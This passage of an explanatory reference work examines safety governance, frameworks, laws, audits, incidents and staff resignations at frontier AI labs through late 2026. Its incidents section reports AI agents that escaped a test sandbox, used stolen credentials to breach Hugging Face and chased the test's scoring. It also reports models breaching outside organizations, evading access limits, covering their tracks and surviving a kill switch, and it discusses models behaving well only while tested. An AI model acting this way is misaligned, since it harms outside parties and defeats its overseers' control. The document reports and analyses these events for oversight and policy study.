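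The 2025 version also gave lower priority to safety drills. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on continuous attempts to defeat its safeguards, which it considered a more durable approach. Such attempts can reveal a weak safeguard, but they do not give managers and engineers practice in deciding what to do once one has failed, which was the purpose of the constant training on aircraft carriers.

OpenAI did not keep its rules up to date with its models. Its April 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical-level model even during development, but did not specify security controls for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level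 for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of taking them from an existing standard.

The framework led OpenAI to pause some training and testing as Astra approached the Critical level. But an employee who thought Astra's safeguards were too weak had no published standard to judge them by. The campaign also criticized OpenAI for leaving the framework unchanged for 17 months despite a promise of yearly reviews. OpenAI had promised only to "potentially" update the framework after each review, so it could have kept that promise without making any changes.

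In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules. The campaign Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found several important commitments only in the older document. The Preparedness Framework makes the advisory group responsible for judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and it covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer policy mostly covers models released to outsiders, and under it OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one commits the company to work with independent testers. Because OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the newer policy, the campaign questioned how committed the company still was to promises that appear only in the older one.

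After the July 2026 breach, OpenAI added more reviews, including one before a model can move from research to internal use and another before public release. That November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions the group must see.

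### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not show that its models were safe enough. This rule was powerful for safety staff because an employee who could show that the safeguards were inadequate did not also have to argue that a pause made commercial sense.

Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports. Anthropic mainly argued that a careful company stopping alone would not make the world safer, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace of development.

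This is the competitive problem that Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2023, and Anthropic's argument has some force. If its rivals would reach the same capabilities a few months later with weaker safeguards, a pause might only change which company got there first. An absolute promise that managers expect to break is also a poor guide to what they will do. But the old rule was most useful when competition was fierce, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause without much risk even without a rule. A safety researcher who wants a pause must now win an argument about rivals' progress as well as one about the model, and colleagues in research or sales may know more about the rivals.

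The new condition does worse than the old pledge on Bowman's LeCun Test. A manager who thinks the danger is nonsense need only claim that the company's lead is too small, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already made some allowance for competition. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Employees can check several of these conditions, but here too a competitor's conduct can give OpenAI a reason to reduce its safeguards.

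### Europe's test of a healthy risk culture

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was the first of these public rules to mention culture directly. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Measure 8.3, these companies commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", a term more common in banking than in nuclear safety. The measure lists seven examples of what such a culture looks like. The table paraphrases them and pairs each with the closest complaint or request from 2024.

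| Sign of a healthy risk culture | What departing staff had said |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | Leike said products had come before safety culture |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Kokotajlo thought people focused on AGI safety were losing influence |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | The Right to Warn signatories said companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight |
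| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework | Leike and Brundage judged OpenAI's culture differently, and neither cited a survey |
| Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report | The signatories wanted an anonymous channel that staff could verify |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The signatories said existing legal protection was too weak |
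| The company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risk that they reasonably believe is true | The signatories feared retaliation |

The survey and the use of reporting channels are the most informative signs, because they concern what staff think and do. A company can satisfy several of the others with a speech or a document. The survey is a small safety climate study, but the company runs its own survey and does not have to publish the results. Because the seven signs are only examples, a company can argue that it has a healthy risk culture without showing all of them.

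Other parts of the chapter give safety staff firmer support. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company should continue development only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. It must review its safety framework after a serious incident or a near miss that reveals such a risk, and give regulators an unredacted copy of the framework. It must also make specific people responsible for managing risk and give them adequate resources. An employee who cannot persuade a manager can point to these commitments, which the company has made to a regulator as well as its staff.

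Most large developers have signed the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta is not on the list.

The code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act, whose duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025. Older models must comply by August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, obtaining access to a model or having it withdrawn from the market. The Act itself does not require a "healthy risk culture", so a signatory that neglected its risk culture would not automatically break the law, but it would find it harder to use the code as proof of compliance. Meta, which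 did not sign the code, has to meet the same legal duties in some other way. The Commission's powers are too recent to tell whether Measure 8.3 will change any company's decisions.

### American laws and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, filled part of the gap in whistleblower law that the Right to Warn signatories had described. It was a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Kokotajlo and Saunders had defended and the governor vetoed in September 2024. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate.

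The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Every month, they must tell each person who made a report what they are doing about it, and every quarter they must normally inform the company's officers and directors of all reports. The quarterly requirement may be the law's most useful feature for a safety team, because a middle manager who ignores an emailed warning cannot easily keep it out of a report that the board must receive.

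SB 53's protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Most of the harms to equality and rights that Gretchen Krueger raised would fall outside that definition. The law also does not meet the fourth Right to Warn principle, because it does not give staff a right to take confidential evidence to the press.

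Besides protecting whistleblowers, SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to a million dollars for a violation. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. These claims are not findings, but they show that outside critics can compare a launch with the company's own rules once its framework is published.

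At the federal level, the companies have made promises but accepted no new legal duties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. OpenAI had already had a board committee for two years, so the accord may matter more at companies without one. It could help safety employees if a new committee or auditor asks for their views, but it does not require either to ask.

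### Auditors and graders

Nearly all these rules rely on companies to describe their own conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims. Miles Brundage, the lead and corresponding author, left OpenAI in October 2024. His co-authors include Cullen O'Keefe, another former OpenAI employee, and Stephen Casper. Because the paper covers so many subjects, being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with all of it.

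Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to examine a whole company, because in their view risk comes from the interaction of its software, its hardware and the way people govern both. A test of one model can miss a danger that arises from a hurried decision or from a system the company uses only internally. This was also the system-safety critics' position. The paper adds a way to act on it:

- Auditors would make a thorough periodic assessment of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture.
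- A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.
- Automated monitoring would follow anything that can change from day to day, such as how a model responds to its users.

The auditors would need access to governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. With this access they could have investigated much of what departing staff said in 2024. Compute records would show how much computing power the Superalignment team requested and received. Minutes and launch documents would show whether managers overruled safety staff, and interviews might reveal whether people were afraid to object. Such an audit would come much closer than any existing rule to showing whether a safety team has real authority.

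Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance. They proposed the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice in AI, as the minimum for all frontier developers. At that level, outsiders rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues said the most advanced companies should soon move to the next level, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the organization more broadly. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels.

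An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The paper therefore calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditing firms, and a separate body to supervise the auditors. It also warns, much as INSAG-4 did, that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits. A legal requirement with strict standards of independence would give companies less freedom to choose a friendly auditor than the voluntary White House accord would.

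The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Governance is only one of several subjects graded, and the panel works mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing a better whistleblower policy, even if its employees would be afraid to use it.

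## Incidents and resignations of 2026

The staff who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly warned of accidents that had not yet happened. Saunders could describe weak security and hurried tests, but he could not name anyone outside the company they had harmed. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers, and Anthropic soon disclosed similar incidents. People who thought these companies were badly run could now cite actual incidents.

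### The Hugging Face breach

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Developers test how well their agents can hack because criminals could use that skill. They run these tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the agents. During one test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. They were seeking information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

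The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out only four days later, on 20 July, that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI's managers presumably had the authority to shut the agents down at any time, but they could not use it to stop an attack that they had not connected with their own test.

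METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

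This was a failure of alignment, because the agents pursued their score in a way their developers did not intend. It was also a failure of containment, because the agents got past both the barriers between them and the barrier around them. Monitoring failed too, since the agents left many messages that a monitoring system might have caught.

On 29 September The New York Times reported that staff had taken concerns about security and the testing of AI systems to OpenAI's executives. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, which summarizes that report, adds that workers were worried about security protocols and monitoring before some of the agents escaped. If executives knew of the weakness that the agents exploited and did not fix it, the breach was clearly a management failure. But general concerns about security would not show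 that executives knew of that weakness, and after an accident someone can usually recall having raised concerns.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI's fixes included a new monitoring system to catch misbehaving agents faster and a requirement that engineers use tougher security guardrails when testing its systems. The company also began to share more information about cases in which models behave badly. The guardrail requirement suggests that engineers had previously been free to test with weaker protection.

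OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, which no company had to do after the complaints of 2024. METR staff and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked from OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied the models' behavior using what OpenAI gave them access to. Their findings about the agents are therefore much firmer than what the public knows about who approved the test, who was supposed to watch it, and whether anyone had asked to stop it.

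### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. One of the models produced a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

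"Misconfigured" implies that the cause was how people set up the tests. A company that runs many tests should expect to make some mistakes of this kind. It matters more that nothing else stopped the models after somebody made one.

Anthropic described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trying tasks and receiving rewards. The company had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier, but it was still willing to stop some work, though only after its models had harmed outsiders.

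These incidents complicate the case against OpenAI's culture because Anthropic's models had done something similar, and former OpenAI employees who cared about safety had founded Anthropic. *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Standard, mentions later incidents that also involved Google's models. The companies test similar abilities and compete for the same customers, so a fault in one company's culture cannot be the whole explanation. Outsiders also cannot rank the companies by the number of incidents they disclose, since a more open company may disclose more of them.

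### Pauses, a cancelled launch and outside evaluators

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Arnold and Bowman had written about such a pause in 2023 and 2024, when it was only a proposal.

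A second pause followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

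OpenAI reported the chatbot incident within five days, whereas it had taken nine days to recognize its part in the July attack. This may mean its monitoring had improved, but one agent contacting a chatbot is a much smaller event, and bad news about earlier incidents kept arriving. On 1 October the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorized access to government websites. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* also mentions an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, the kind of failure that makes rules about who may stop an agent much less useful.

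OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. That same week, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at its annual developer conference for a fifth of Astra's price, Agence France-Presse reported. Having a substitute to sell must have made withholding Astra easier, but the decision is still the best example so far of a frontier company giving up a planned launch on safety grounds.

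The companies also promised more outside scrutiny. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He said Anthropic would let evaluators such as METR check whether it kept its safety commitments and how well aligned its models were. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators would then already be working inside the company when something went wrong, instead of arriving for six days afterwards. Free Press Journal describes their task as verifying and assessing, so the company would still decide whether to stop.

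Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training these models, disagreed with Amodei. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". He mentioned the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, and called Amodei's concerns a distraction. Nvidia would lose sales in a general slowdown, but Huang identified a real weakness in Amodei's position, since a chief executive who considers his company's pace dangerous can slow it without waiting for his rivals.

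### Resignations before and after the breach

Two people who resigned in February, months before the breach, made complaints much like those of 2024. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In a public letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. According to Tech Brew (2026), he felt constant pressure to set aside what mattered most and planned to study poetry.

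Sharma did not say which decisions he had in mind or exactly why he was leaving, and his warning extended beyond AI. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge later that month, but nothing in the letter connects the two. The letter suggests that safety staff could feel production pressure even at the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and compared its direction to Facebook's. Users had told the chatbot things they might tell nobody else. OpenAI said it would label advertisements and that they would not influence the answers, but Hitzig feared the company would abandon these promises as it came to depend on the income. Her complaint rested on the same argument about incentives as that of the Right to Warn signatories, though it had little to do with alignment.

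The people who resigned in September, after the breach, expressed more alarm. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. He said the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so, like Kokotajlo, he gave up money by leaving.

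Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* reports that after Coxon left, Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind and Joe Benton left Anthropic. The article does not give their individual reasons. Mint reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left earlier.

Many who agreed with Coxon stayed in their jobs and spoke out anyway. In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories were about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier companies. Even if her guess is too high, far more people signed the petition than the Right to Warn letter, which had thirteen signatories.

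### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson gave the fullest account of a company's organizational problems. He resigned from OpenAI at the start of October and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

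Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, which Altman and Brockman had defended against Leike in 2024. In a later radio interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the method had worked well for chatbots. There is usually time to correct a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent acts in the world, and its mistake may already have damaged somebody else's systems by the time anyone notices.

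Robinson thought OpenAI was attached to the method because it had worked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He thought its people had succeeded through extreme confidence, and that such people naturally begin with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He called his colleagues smart and hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but he thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

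The essay calls for two changes, both quoted in Mint: AI companies should rely more on existing safety expertise from other fields, and before they build systems significantly more capable than today's, they need new science to ensure that those systems make safe choices when nobody is looking.

The first change Robinson wanted was for AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In the interview, he illustrated redundancy with an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other checks catch the error before it causes a disaster. Anthropic's misconfigured tests illustrate the same risk, because an ordinary mistake was enough to let a model reach strangers' computers. Robinson thought AI companies did not know how to build such protection, but that people in other industries did.

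Robinson said developers are training models that are good at breaking out of sandboxes. His second change addresses the danger that a model may become better at escaping than people are at confining it, which redundancy may not contain. Its developers would then have to depend on the model wanting to do the right thing. Tests might not reveal whether it does, because, as he says in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, a model may recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Robinson therefore did not expect a better culture to make up for unsolved technical problems.

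The weakest part of his argument is the link between iterative deployment and the breach. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while customers were using them, so a slower schedule of public releases would not by itself have prevented the attack. His criticism fits better if it includes the company's internal work, where staff also seem to have relied on fixing safeguards after they failed. The remedy would then have to begin with training and testing.

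He was also vague about what AI companies should copy. When the interviewer, Scott Simon, asked for an example of a safety rule, he described the airport and said AI had no equivalent yet. He suggested that the government could make redundancy an expectation. A company following his advice would still have to work out which checks it needs, who performs them and what happens when two of them give conflicting results.

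Robinson wrote the safety reports himself, so readers may wonder why he had not objected earlier. Punto Informatico raises this doubt about all insiders who criticize what they helped to build, but adds that they know its weak points better than anyone else. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental shift in the company's thinking, but he had found that nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. If he oversaw 12 safety reports and could not find time to question the method behind them, that supports his complaint about haste, although the only evidence is his own account.

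In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company also said that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

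The second half of that answer is true, and no spokesperson could have said it in 2024. But OpenAI paused training after failures, which is the pattern Robinson objected to. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better defence, because it acted on its own tests before release. Neither example supports the claim that its models never outgrow its safeguards, because they did in July.

### Three dismissals

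Robinson's essay appeared two days after OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

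Weeks earlier, all three had used their freedom to criticize. Balesni wrote on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing.

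Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it to catch plans to misbehave. Korbak had argued for months that OpenAI was losing this ability. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve it. He said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

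On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their answers to several rumours. They denied being the source for an article in The Information about new OpenAI designs that are harder to monitor, and said they had coordinated with directors and senior executives when speaking to outsiders. They also said Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.

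OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They did not describe the breach because they generally keep employment matters private. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also said OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors, and agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models would require an industry-wide commitment.

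Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the two statements alone. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and researchers who sincerely care about safety can still break a reasonable rule. Zvi reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people inside offered no comment. He thinks outsiders sided with the researchers because of OpenAI's track record. Insiders may have stayed silent out of fear or out of ordinary discretion about former colleagues.

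Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to speak. A just culture depends on staff knowing what conduct is unacceptable, and OpenAI's statements do not specify which of the three employees' actions it considered unacceptable. A cautious employee might tell METR less, or not report an accidental click. In their letter, the three warned that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI could reduce the damage without publishing private details by telling its staff which kinds of contact with evaluators it permits.

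Whistleblower law may not help in cases like this, because California's SB 53 does not protect reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR. Evaluators who work inside a company would depend daily on conversations like Korbak's, so the embedded-evaluator pledge will need clear rules on what employees may tell them.

### How the complaints compare with 2024

The table uses the same subjects as the comparison of the 2024 complaints and adds the state of alignment research.

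| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Leike's team struggled for compute | Robinson wants safety expertise from other industries |
| Authority | Leike could not change the leaders' priorities | Staff reportedly took concerns about security to executives before agents escaped |
| Process | Saunders criticized hurried tests and weak security | Robinson says safety work lacks redundancy and planning |
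| Incentives | The Right to Warn signatories pointed to financial motives | Hitzig objects to advertising, Coxon to the race for self-improving AI |
| Freedom to speak | Exit agreements silenced people who had left | Dismissed researchers fear that current staff will stay silent |
| Alignment | Saunders said nobody knew how to control AGI | Robinson says capabilities are outrunning the science |

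Robinson's remark about sprinting between launches resembles Leike's about shiny products, and OpenAI again replied that it was strengthening its safeguards. The request for people from nuclear power and aviation is newer. Leike had asked his colleagues to change their culture themselves, but Robinson thought they lacked the knowledge to do it.

Between 2024 and October 2026, the evidence changed more than the complaints did. In 2024, readers had to decide how far to trust a former employee's account of meetings and priorities. By October 2026, they also had dates, a count of agents, an outside investigation and admissions from several companies. This evidence makes it hard to deny that safeguards failed, but it reveals much less about why they failed, and in particular whether managers overruled people who had asked for better ones.

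Company leaders have also become more open to slowing down. In 2024 Altman said he would accept delays, and by September 2026 he had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Critics and executives now agree more about the size of the danger than about whether the present companies can manage it.

A Federal Trade Commission investigation may eventually fill some of the gaps. The Washington Post reported at the end of September that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, was looking into AI safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the scope was unclear. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents, which could include the warnings staff gave before the agents escaped and the replies they received.

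## How much was taken from safety research

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and airports. Researchers had been recommending something similar since 2018, so the staff who resigned in 2024 and the people who wrote the later rules had plenty of research to draw on, but most of them used little of it. Academic papers borrowed heavily from safety research. The staff who resigned took little more than a phrase or a comparison from it, and the rule writers took most of their ideas about organizations from whistleblower law, company boards and bank supervision.

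### Grading the main texts

One way to test this is to look for the strongest thing that each text openly takes from safety research, or from industries that have long managed serious hazards. The grades, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. *Phrase*: the writer uses a term such as "safety culture" but takes nothing else.
2. *Analogy*: the writer compares AI with another hazardous activity.
3. *Practice*: the writer names a specific method from such an industry, such as a safety case or incident reporting.
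4. *Research*: the writer cites the research, or a company hires people who know it.

The grades are this reference's own, and another reader might grade some texts a step higher or lower. Board committees and protection from retaliation do not count as safety-research practices here, because they come from other fields. Accidental resemblance to safety research does not count either, so Yudkowsky gets no grade for wanting leaders who understand the danger. The clearest case of the top grade is Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), which cites accident researchers and aviation standards and turns their lessons into duties for alignment researchers.

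| Text | Grade | Strongest borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| **Before May 2024** | | |
| Yudkowsky | None | |
| Dietterich | Research | The five HRO principles |
| Critch and Krueger | Research | HRO studies and Perrow |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Research | Both sides of the dispute over accidents |
| Dobbe | Research | Leveson's system safety |
| Arnold, 2022 | Research | Weick and Sutcliffe, mostly through a summary |
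| Hendrycks and colleagues | Research | Work on safety culture and HROs |
| **Statements of 2024** | | |
| Leike | Phrase | "Safety culture" |
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | None | |
| Gretchen Krueger | None | |
| Saunders | Analogy | Apollo and the Titanic |
| Brundage | Phrase | "Safety culture" |
| **Alignment posts** | | |
| Critch | None | |
| Arnold, July 2024 | Phrase | "Safety culture" |
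| Bowman | Practice | Safety cases |
| Casper | Research | The system-safety critics |
| **Rules** | | |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Practice | Safety drills, though with lower priority |
| EU safety and security chapter | Practice | Analysis of incidents and near misses |
| California's SB 53 | Practice | Incident reporting |
| **Texts of 2026** | | |
| Brundage and colleagues | Practice | Reviews after serious incidents |
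| Robinson | Practice | Redundant checks |
| Navaie | Research | Accident research and aviation standards |

Six of the seven texts from before May 2024 cite safety research, but none of the five statements by departing staff does. Part of the difference comes from the kind of writing, since readers don't expect footnotes in a resignation post and laws rarely cite sociology. A low grade doesn't show that a writer didn't know the research. Arnold had studied high-reliability organizations in 2022, but his July 2024 post gets the lowest grade because it doesn't mention them.

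A high grade does not show that anyone used the research to run an AI company. Dietterich wrote mainly for organizations that use AI, and Critch and Krueger wanted material for technical work. None of the top-graded texts earned that grade because a company had hired safety specialists from another industry. Robinson came closest by asking companies to rely on such specialists.

### Whistleblowers and boards

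The Right to Warn signatories asked for a "culture of open criticism", not a safety culture. They started from a gap in whistleblower law and mainly demanded anonymous channels and freedom from retaliation. Campaigners have continued to draw on whistleblower law. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that the law protect people who disclose dangers to public safety, health or national security, including catastrophic risks. The guide labels the recommendations that are specific to AI and presents the rest as good practice for any whistleblowing law. AIWI also lists lawyers who represent AI whistleblowers for free.

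The EU's safety chapter also draws on this tradition. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* leaves companies' duties under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive in place. The experts who led the drafting still thought legal protection was too limited, and asked the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to open a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and deadlines for a response.

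Whistleblower law and the reporting culture that Reason described serve different purposes. A whistleblower usually accuses an employer, often after managers have ignored a warning, and needs protection because the employer may retaliate. In a reporting culture, staff routinely tell the organization about small failures, including their own. A company could treat its whistleblowers perfectly and still learn nothing from the many minor errors that no employee would take to a regulator.

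The EU chapter takes its committee structure from corporate governance. It suggests that a risk or audit committee of the board oversee systemic risk, while the heads of research or product manage it. An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, monitors the work, and an internal auditor checks whether it is adequate. This arrangement is close to the independent safety units that the INSAG-4 panel wanted in nuclear organizations, although it uses the job titles of a large bank.

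Brundage and colleagues also borrowed from finance, proposing an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. They noted that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms, which answers the objection that AI companies have too many secrets to let auditors in.

Committees and auditors pass information up to directors, who then decide. The Berkeley researchers were most struck that authority passed down to whichever sailor could see the problem. An organization can do both, but the AI rules include only the upward reporting.

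### "Risk culture" and the banks

The phrase "risk culture" in Measure 8.3 of the EU chapter comes from finance, where it became common after the 2008 crisis. Power, Ashby and Palermo (2013), in *Risk culture in financial organisations*, observed that interest in organizational culture had risen sharply since the crisis and practitioners, especially in financial services, were leading the debate.

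The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gave supervisors a framework for judging risk culture, meaning an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviour towards risk. Its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014) lists four indicators of a sound risk culture, three of which reappear in the same order in the EU measure.

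| Financial Stability Board, 2014 | EU Measure 8.3 |
|---|---|
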